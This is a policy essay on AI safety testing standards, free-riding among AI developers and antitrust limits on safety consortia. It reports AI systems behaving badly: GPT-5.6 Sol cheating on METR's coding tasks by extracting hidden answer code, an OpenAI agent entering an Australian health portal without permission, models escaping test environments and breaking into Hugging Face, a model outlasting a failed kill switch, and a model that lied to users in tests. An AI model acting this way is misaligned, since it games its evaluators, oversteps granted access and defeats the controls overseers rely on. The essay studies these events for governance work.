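In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how good OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at software work (METR, 2026). It used the "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

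METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had run in the same test setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

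The same test results can give different success rates depending on how the testers count cheating. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers drop those four attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

METR didn't consider any of its three figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and fell short of the level of self-improvement that OpenAI calls Critical. It based this judgement on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement is reasonable, but the outside assessment depended partly on the developer's own numbers.

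### What a body would have to settle

A shared standard would have to specify which risks it covers, which tasks to use, how hard testers should try to draw out a capability, how to score the results, what threshold triggers safeguards, and who is qualified to run the test.

METR tested software skills, so even a precise result would have revealed little about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. METR also focused on what the model could do rather than whether it would misbehave, because METR thinks capability matters more for the risk of losing control of current models.

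The tasks have to be hard enough for the models being tested. METR's longest tasks take a person about a day, so it has little evidence about longer ones. Excluding cheating also removed several of its most informative long tasks. The 95% confidence interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's capabilities, and too little of it can make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably one without the usual restrictions. Testing such a version keeps refusals from hiding what the model can do. The number of attempts also matters. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, a single attempt will usually fail, but 20 independent attempts have about a 64% chance of at least one success. Two honest testers could therefore report opposite results because one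 had the budget for more attempts.

The best scoring rule depends on the purpose of the test. METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for judging whether a model can do a software engineer's job, since an engineer who steals the answer hasn't done the work. But in a test of hacking ability, breaking into the scoring system is evidence of danger, and counting it as failure would make the model look safer than it is. The rule could even reward a developer for not fixing the cheating, because a model that cheats more scores lower and may stay below the threshold.

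Suppose a body required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon of 24 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol would not need them under METR's usual rule but would under the other two. Even under the usual rule, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 40 hours, so the standard would have to specify whether the safeguards apply when the central estimate reaches 24 hours or when the upper end of the interval does.

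The result also depended on who ran the test. A tester who accepted the automatic scores without checking them would probably have reported more than 270 hours and noticed nothing wrong. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. It was written for a group of nine countries and the EU.

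A standard for auditors would need to cover their contracts as well as their expertise, because a developer may control what even a skilled tester can publish. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

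### How far developers already agree

Developers have made many of these choices for themselves in their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve included safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven companies said they intended to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing.

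The companies roughly agree on which risks matter. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, while Cohere focuses on more immediate risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

Their thresholds for biological and similar weapons also look alike at first.

| Developer | Threshold | Who would get help | What they could then do |
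|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain, and deploy, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon |
| OpenAI | High | People with a basic technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1 | Groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
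| Microsoft | High | Moderately skilled people, or experts | Develop and deliver a known threat, or a novel one in the case of experts |

Anthropic's threshold requires "significant" help and OpenAI's requires "meaningful" help, so anyone trying to turn the two into a single test would have to decide what score meets either description. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that METR quoted, and its wording may have changed.

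The companies also measure help against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a competitor already sells a model that offers the same help, a new model could cross OpenAI's threshold but arguably not Meta's. For models below its critical threshold, Meta's framework also lets the company weigh risks against benefits when deciding how to release them, according to an extract in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

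The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found further differences in how often developers test and how large a buffer they leave below a threshold. Developers that test less often need a larger buffer. If a model's score rises by 3 points a month and its developer tests every six months, the score can rise 18 points between tests. With a buffer of 10 points, the model could cross the threshold before the next test.

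A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) observed that companies often leave thresholds implicit in their responses, such as restricting access, instead of basing them on measurable evidence of harm. Signatories to the EU's code, however, must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. A shared body could probably agree on a list of risks quickly, because the existing lists overlap, but it would have to negotiate measurable thresholds almost from scratch.

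### Why a published test wears out

Compatibility standards work because they are published, but publishing a safety test can make it lose its value, since developers may then train their models on the questions, deliberately or not.

OpenAI found this in SWE-bench Verified, a popular public test of 500 programming problems from public code projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company used GPT-5 to question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its ID. Because SWE-bench Verified is a coding test, this doesn't prove that any safety test has leaked.

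Nobody needs to have cheated for this to happen. Many developers train on public code, and the problems and their solutions were in it.

OpenAI also had experienced engineers check 138 problems that one of its models often failed. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as rejecting a correct fix because it didn't use a function name that the problem never mentioned. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test, so a model that hadn't seen the answers would struggle to score above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* likewise labels the test "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in it were broken too.

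The effect of a leak depends on what the safety test measures. If the test checks whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, a developer can train the model to refuse those exact requests and get a better score without making it much safer. If the test measures a dangerous capability, leaked answers could make the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer that wanted to avoid safeguards could instead train the model to fail the known questions.

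Some test content is also dangerous in itself. To score a question about making a pathogen easier to spread, testers need a correct answer, and an answer key would be useful to a terrorist. MLCommons, a consortium that writes AI benchmarks, withholds the exact attacks it uses to test whether users can get past a chatbot's safeguards.

Open membership makes it very difficult to keep a test secret. Anyone can join an IETF mailing list and read the drafts. If a safety body worked the same way, a developer could read a test before its model took it. Bluetooth's founders did not have this problem, because studying the specification in advance helps a headset maker build a better headset.

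### Ways to hide part of a test

MLCommons publishes the method behind its AILuminate benchmark but keeps the official test prompts secret. The benchmark checks how ordinary chatbots respond to prompts across 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes 12,000 practice prompts and another 12,000 for the official test. Developers can practise with the first set, but can publish a result under MLCommons' name only after an official run on the second. The right to advertise a grade is therefore a club good, much like the right to use the Wi-Fi logo.

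This isn't a test for frontier dangers. MLCommons released a draft, version 0.5, of a companion test for attacks on safeguards, and said the draft's error rates weren't yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. It planned a full version for early 2026.

The official prompts and the AI system that grades the answers are both private, so developers and the public have to trust MLCommons to keep the prompts secret and grade fairly. Members and sponsors pay MLCommons. Its *Get Involved* page lists dues of $90,000 a year for a large company, plus a $90,000 joining fee, while academics and individuals join free. The working group behind AILuminate is open to non-members, and MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its participants. A non-member can read the method, 1,200 sample prompts and the published grades, and can ask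 for the full practice set, but can't check the official prompts.

MLCommons must also trust the developers. When it sends a secret prompt to a model on a developer's servers, the developer could keep a copy.

Regularly replacing the prompts limits the damage. MLCommons keeps prompts in reserve and spent 2026 building a system that retires a prompt when it stops distinguishing between models (MLCommons, 2026). MLCommons cites a review that scored 26 AI benchmarks on how well they would keep their value. The median score was 5 out of 100, and AILuminate scored 75.

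New questions make it hard to compare scores over time. MLCommons is adopting item response theory, the statistical method behind exams such as the SAT, which estimates a question's difficulty separately from the ability of whoever answers it. In the simplest version, the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(difficulty − ability)). A model with an ability of 1 succeeds on 73% of questions with a difficulty of 0 and 50% of those with a difficulty of 1. If the harder questions replaced the easier ones, the model's raw score would fall by 23 percentage points, but its estimated ability would stay the same.

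The public has to trust the body to make these adjustments properly. The body also needs a regular income to keep paying for new questions. Non-members can study the rules for replacing questions without seeing the questions.

An outside body, such as METR or a government institute, can hold the test instead. Donors or taxpayers then pay, and the public has to trust the tester's competence and independence. Non-members learn whatever the tester is allowed to publish. But the developer may still see the questions if the model stays on the developer's servers.

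In August 2026, Google DeepMind tried out a sealed computing environment in which evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The auditing organisation AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute used this environment to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

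The environment ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators still had to trust Google's security technology, although cryptographic checks reduced how much trust they needed. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving supported OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software, but a routine testing programme would need steadier funding. The pilot also used a small, older model, and a developer may be more reluctant to put its most valuable model into a system that outsiders help to run.

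A body can also give different people different levels of access. Anyone might read the method and some harmless samples, developers might get practice questions, and only vetted testers would see the live or hazardous ones. Most consortia sell their higher tiers, but here that would let a developer pay to see the questions it will be tested on. Access should depend on whether someone needs the material and can keep it safe, so an independent biologist might see more than a founding company. Everyone else would have to trust whoever did the vetting. For biological questions, a government could do it at public expense, since governments already clear people to handle secrets.

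Hiding a test makes its mistakes harder to find. OpenAI's engineers could identify flaws in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the problems and the code that scored the answers. A company that failed a secret test would have to trust the body that the questions were sound. The body could let a few experts with no ties to developers check the live questions, and publish the harmless ones after retiring them. A company such as Cohere could then find out whether its result was unfair, but possibly a year after losing customers because of it.

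## Free-riding on safety among AI developers

A well-designed safety test helps only if developers run it and act on the result. Each step takes time or money, and a developer can leave the work and expense to its rivals. It can use test methods that others have published, keep quiet about its own accidents, or release a model while more careful companies are still checking theirs.

### Borrowed methods and unreported accidents

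Copying a published method is the least harmful form of free-riding. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. The later companies saved some work. Anthropic had to pay for the original, but it probably gained from being copied, since a rival that runs the same checks is less able to undercut it.

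Running the tests is the expensive part. In a human uplift trial, some volunteers attempt a task with an AI model's help and others without it, which shows how much the model would help someone make, say, a biological weapon. The results would be useful to every developer with a similarly capable model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers and found that none had run such a trial on the flagship model it examined. Each may be hoping that another company will pay for one, though some may not want to know the results.

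Withholding news of an accident does more damage. A developer that stays silent avoids the bad publicity that other companies accept when they publish reports, and it still learns from those reports.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, got into a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme without permission. Australia's prime minister made this public on 23 September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the government considered the disclosure of the incident inadequate.

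Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI confirmed in September that models had escaped from test environments. Fladgate also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. With so many cases, a duty to report "incidents" means little until someone defines which ones count.

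OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding agreement to probe each other's models for weaknesses. Each could stop cooperating if the other did, so neither could easily free-ride. But the agreement would cover only models already on sale, and each company would still keep its accidents during training secret.

### Scoring companies against their promises

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on topics such as testing, security and sharing information. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the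 rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The Forum asks applicants for a track record on safety, so this gap doesn't show that membership improved the members' behavior. Some of the other companies also develop few models of their own, so commitments about protecting a model barely apply to them.

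All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum where they could share information, because they all belonged to a government-run consortium. Only seven got credit for a forum that actually shared information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

The main objection to these scores is that they measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft, but a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. Other points were too easy to earn. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, largely because companies that make neither got full marks. The study also can't show whether making a promise changed what any company did.

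The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, instead asked seven experts to grade each company in up to six areas. It gave them evidence on 37 indicators, collected up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a survey of the companies. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

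Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the panel's members are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk. The choice of indicators is also open to criticism. One counts whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another whether it endorsed a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence that the institute organised. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has difficulty telling poor disclosure from poor practice.

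Still, the four companies that appear in both studies rank in almost the same order, with only OpenAI and Anthropic changing places. Either both studies detect a real difference in how careful these companies are, or both give higher scores to companies that publish a lot.

Mistral's result is a reason not to judge developers' safety efforts by counting signatures. The company signed the EU's entire code of practice, yet it came last in the index and had no published safety framework when the institute collected its evidence. The European Commission couldn't yet fine anyone under the AI Act, so Mistral may have had little reason to hurry.

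### Precautions that depend on rivals

The most harmful form of free-riding is releasing a model while others delay theirs for testing. Suppose two developers finish equally capable models on the same day, and proper testing takes a month. If one skips the tests, it has the market to itself for that month and may keep many of the customers it wins. The careful developer loses those sales, and the public is exposed to an untested model anyway.

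Developers have responded by accounting for their rivals in their safety policies. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises unconditionally to maintain its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, but it no longer promises to pause whenever it can't keep risks acceptably low.

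An appendix sets out how Anthropic's actions will depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument themselves, it will match or exceed their level of protection, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a better precaution that would cost Anthropic no more to copy, it will make a significant effort to keep up but won't necessarily delay anything.

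This doesn't cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case, although it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026). The condition that *all* competitors be careful is also hard to meet. If there are five competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five do is about 33%.

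The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, starts with required safeguards and lets OpenAI lower them if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, so the clause may change.

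The requirement to remain more protective than the careless developer still allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a lot. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and the careless developer's rate 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still meet the requirement. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere, every developer can argue that its own model adds very little risk. These small increases can add up to a large one across several developers.

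Anthropic's earlier policies had a similar escape clause. Williams and Freund explain that the first version applied only in an extreme emergency, while the second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic's promises were therefore already conditional in principle, but Version 3.0 replaced strict requirements that it could relax with looser ones that it may tighten.

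There is a good case for such clauses. A firm that takes precautions as long as its rivals do gives them a reason to continue, as in the repeated version of the safety model. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could mean an expensive pause. Williams and Freund conclude that being honest about this is better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't keep.

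Critics see the same clauses as permission to defect. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew objections as soon as it appeared. A Future of Life Institute reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause. Even Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy Anthropic's weaker commitments without the public risk reports it introduced alongside them.

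Both readings are plausible, and which is right depends largely on what companies can find out about one another. A developer can't reward its rivals' precautions if it can't see them, and Wang and colleagues found that most companies published almost nothing about how they protect their models. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies. If every developer waits for strong evidence about all the others, none of them will take a precaution, even if all are willing to. An outside body that checked every developer could provide that evidence, which may be the best argument for creating the Standards Authority.

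### The pauses of 2026

Developers do sometimes accept burdens that their rivals avoid. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. OpenAI then found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability in its framework.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the response. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) on its latest models intended for release. It also paused its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. The new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

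Some safety work will continue to use computing power. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI could therefore do about a sixth less of that work than a rival with the same total computing power that skipped the monitoring.

Anthropic, which had also had containment failures, announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September an automatic kill switch failed at OpenAI, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it. That month OpenAI paused more of the work on its most capable models and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been adept at lying to users in tests.

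No consortium required any of this, but the companies were mostly responding to their own accidents, which could expose them to lawsuits, investigations and a loss of customers. The chemical industry's programme likewise seems to have reduced accidents, which hurt the companies themselves, but not pollution. A model that lies to its users is also a poor product. The delays were modest too, since GPT-6 Astra went on sale in early September and GPT-6.1 was only an update to it.

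According to Fladgate, Mark Zuckerberg has argued that AI companies already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinating. The pauses partly support him. But The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped. Its natural incentives weren't strong enough to make it extend its monitoring until after the breach.

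Developers' financial incentives to take precautions are likely to be weakest where most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and prevents a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage. It is worth taking, because it saves $100 million on average. But if the developer expects to pay for only 30% of the damage, the precaution saves the developer just $30 million on average, so it has no financial reason to take it.

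That September, Anthropic decided not to give Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release, which was less encouraging than its pause. Fladgate describes the decision as a first for a major model. In the same month, Amodei called for outside evaluators with permanent access to developers. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but the institute had no power to require testing.

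### Developers outside the voluntary bodies

Careful developers also have to consider companies that may never join them. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best models overall. If the same gap holds for dangerous capabilities, withholding a model protects the public for only about four months before anyone can download a similar one. A 30-day test before release would take up about a quarter of a developer's lead over its open-weight competitors.

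The estimate is an average for general ability, so the gap could be longer or shorter for hacking or biology. The followers also learn from the leaders by studying their research and sometimes by training on their models' answers. If the leaders paused, the followers would probably slow down too, so the lead would shrink by less than the length of the pause. Anthropic's case for conditional promises is therefore strongest if its rivals can keep advancing without learning from its work.

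Even four months can be useful, because software companies could use a new model to find and fix weaknesses in their products before attackers had anything as good. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was urgent to prepare for similar developments outside the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

Mistral, which releases open-weight models, told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's index penalises its approach. It said that businesses can add the safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe is itself a risk. This is a reasonable answer for a bank setting up a chatbot, but it doesn't address people who download the model to remove its controls.

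Developers outside a voluntary body can still be regulated. The institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published safety frameworks, and that their grades largely reflected Chinese regulation. Those developers may take precautions that Western reviewers rarely see. But an American consortium can't count on Chinese rules to cover the same risks, and it would have difficulty checking.

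### Making it costly to stay out

A law can reduce the advantage of staying outside a voluntary body by imposing the same duties on everyone. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both California's frontier AI law and the EU's code, which suggests that legal duties at least get companies to document their precautions. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers warned that such laws will achieve little if companies can treat compliance as a formality.

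The original 2025 draft of California's SB 813 took a different approach. The state would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have had a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. In the terms of the safety model, this defence is a benefit that outsiders can't get. It could also attract careless developers, who would look for the most lenient certifier, and the people they harmed would find it harder to win compensation.

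Australia announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate requirements for any frontier AI company that wants to operate there. Companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks and keep up with changing rules. They would also have to notify the government of incidents "rapidly". A new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties. As Piper Alderman points out, the government hasn't yet published a draft law or a starting date, or said which companies and incidents the law would cover.

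The government also hasn't said whether it will protect companies that report their own accidents. A parliamentary committee recommended expanding the limits on how the government can use voluntarily disclosed information against the company that provided it. The government agreed to explore something similar but left it out of the November announcement. Suppose an incident carries a $20 million fine, and the regulator has a 30% chance of discovering it without a report. A company that reports the incident would pay $20 million, while one that hides it would pay $6 million on average. To make reporting worthwhile, the regulator would have to cut the fine to below $6 million for companies that report, or raise it above about $67 million for those it catches hiding an incident.

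Australia is a fairly small market, and some developers might leave rather than comply. The United States has more power over them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. But Anthropic had the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index the following month, so the target wasn't a careless outsider. The threat of such an order encourages companies to join a safety body only if they expect membership to make one less likely.

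Business customers could ask for proof of an audit, much as Ford and General Motors required their suppliers to certify to ISO 14001, and so could insurers. In late 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. A blanket exclusion doesn't reward a developer for being careful, but a lower premium for audited developers would. Insurers may need more information about accidents before they can set such a premium, and developers that hide accidents make that information harder to get.

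## What competition law lets a body of rivals do

A safety body trying to stop free-riding could shut out developers that skip its tests, fine members that break its rules, or have all its members delay a release together. Cartels use the same methods to keep prices up. Judges have to distinguish safety bodies from cartels, and American judges are wary of taking members' word that they are not running a cartel.

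### Which agreements get a hearing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. It doesn't apply to a developer that decides on its own to delay a model, because that developer hasn't made an agreement with anyone.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and naked limits on output, as illegal per se, which means they won't consider a justification. Developers that built a testing laboratory together could argue that it improved their products, but if they simply agreed to release fewer models, a court might not consider their reasons. Both the government and customers can sue, and customers who win collect three times their losses.

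### Shutting a firm out

Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, relied on private telephone lines to members of the New York Stock Exchange. In 1959 the Exchange told its members to disconnect him and refused to say why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the Exchange had broken antitrust law. The Exchange's legal duty to regulate its members might have justified the order if it had given Silver notice, an explanation and a chance to reply.

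*Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) limited that ruling. A buying cooperative of about 100 office supply shops had expelled one of them, Pacific Stationery, without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the lack of a hearing didn't make the expulsion illegal per se. A cooperative has to be able to enforce reasonable rules, and Pacific could still buy from the cooperative's warehouse, though it lost its share of the profits. The per se rule would generally apply only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something shops needed to compete.

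Expulsion from the Frontier Model Forum would probably pass this test, since a developer can sell its models without being a member. Expulsion from a body might fail it if every large customer required that body's approval. This creates a problem for a consortium, because a benefit large enough to keep firms from leaving may also be one that an excluded firm can't compete without.

A certification mark becomes risky for a similar reason. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that the American Gas Association had tested its gas burner unfairly and refused it a seal of approval, and that gas companies then wouldn't supply gas for the burner. The Supreme Court let the claim go ahead. Being refused the seal might have done little damage by itself, but the manufacturer couldn't sell burners to customers who couldn't get gas for them.

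Gatekeepers that act alone face less risk under Section 1. Apple acted alone when it limited the life of website certificates in its own browser after the CA/Browser Forum had rejected the limit in a vote. The same rule would have been harder to defend if the browser makers had agreed on it privately. An insurer or cloud provider can likewise decide on its own to require a safety audit.

### Safety as a defence

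The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had chosen competition, and the engineers couldn't exempt themselves just because they thought it was bad for their profession.

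This is a serious obstacle for a joint slowdown, which rests on much the same argument. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that courts might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. The second part of that distinction is weak, because the engineers' society lost even though a badly designed bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer.

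A better distinction may be how much the agreement covers. The engineers' ban applied to every project. A pause that started only when a model failed a specific test, and ended when its developer fixed the problem, would restrict much less. The Court also accepted that ethical rules can sometimes promote competition. A shared test that shows customers which models are safer might qualify, because it gives them another basis for choosing between models.

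### When joint research slows precautions

Competition law can also stop a consortium from undermining safety. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The companies had been sharing research on pollution controls since the 1950s and licensing the resulting patents to one another for free. That arrangement looks like a sensible answer to free-riding, since every company contributed and could use the results.

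The government alleged that the car makers had also agreed not to get ahead of one another. By its account, they delayed a device for controlling crankcase fumes by a year and told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before their 1967 models. After the state approved four devices made by outside suppliers, the car makers found that they could fit their own to the 1966 models.

The companies settled later that year without admitting anything. The consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, barred them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls and restricted their exchange of confidential research. It also required them to license existing patents on the controls to outsiders without charge.

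Because the case never went to trial, we can't be sure how much the arrangement delayed anything. But delay is plausible, because a company that knows its rivals won't install a device has little reason to hurry with its own. AI developers that wrote a common set of tests could come to a similar understanding that nobody will do more than the tests require. A rule that members may always exceed the standard and say so publicly would make that less likely.

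### Who the 2004 Act protects

A dispute over boiler safety devices shows why standards bodies wanted protection of their own. In 1971 one manufacturer used its position on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to obtain a letter suggesting that a competitor's device was dangerous, and its salesmen showed the letter to customers. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable for triple damages, even though the society had gained nothing.

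The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 reduced that risk by requiring courts to judge a standards body's work on standards under the rule of reason. It also limits a body's liability to actual damages if the body notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting the work. The protection extends to checking whether products meet the standard, but not to fixing prices, dividing up markets or exchanging sales and cost data not needed for the work.

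To qualify, a body must write voluntary consensus standards through a process with openness, balance, due process and appeals. These requirements are close to ANSI's, and a body controlled by three developers would probably not meet them.

The members don't share the protection, because the Act's definition of a standards body excludes its participants. If a court found that a protected body and its members had together caused $20 million in losses, the body would owe $20 million, but the members could owe three times that. The plaintiffs could try to collect the full $60 million from a single member. A company therefore can't reduce its legal risk just by acting through a committee.

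An older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, does protect companies that take part in joint research and testing, on similar terms. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls this protection partial. The law could cover a shared project to develop test methods. It generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict members' other research, so it would offer little help to developers that agreed to slow down.

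### The European approach

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally raises no competition concern if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it and outsiders can use it on fair terms. A safety body that made its standard compulsory for members would lose that presumption, though the agreement could still be lawful.

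Under the guidelines, benefits to society, such as less pollution, can also justify an agreement. The people who benefit must substantially overlap with the product's consumers, and the agreement must meet other conditions, such as restricting competition no more than necessary. AI safety isn't among the guidelines' examples, but an agreement that reduced the risk of a pandemic might meet the overlap condition, since a pandemic would threaten chatbot users along with everyone else. In the United States, the engineers' case leaves much less room for that kind of argument.

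In 2021 the European Commission also fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. All three had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it reported the cartel. The Commission did not object to the companies standardising the opening through which drivers add the cleaning fluid.

### The dispute of 2026

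AI companies worried about antitrust law before anyone sued them. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argued that fear of investigation could deter them even from plainly beneficial cooperation.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei publicly called for AI companies in democratic countries to coordinate. Under his proposal, as Holland & Knight describe it, a model that showed a dangerous ability, such as breaking into software by itself, would have to pass agreed checks before its developer could take it further. Companies might also limit the computing power they used for training, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei accepted that some of this would need government help, and asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

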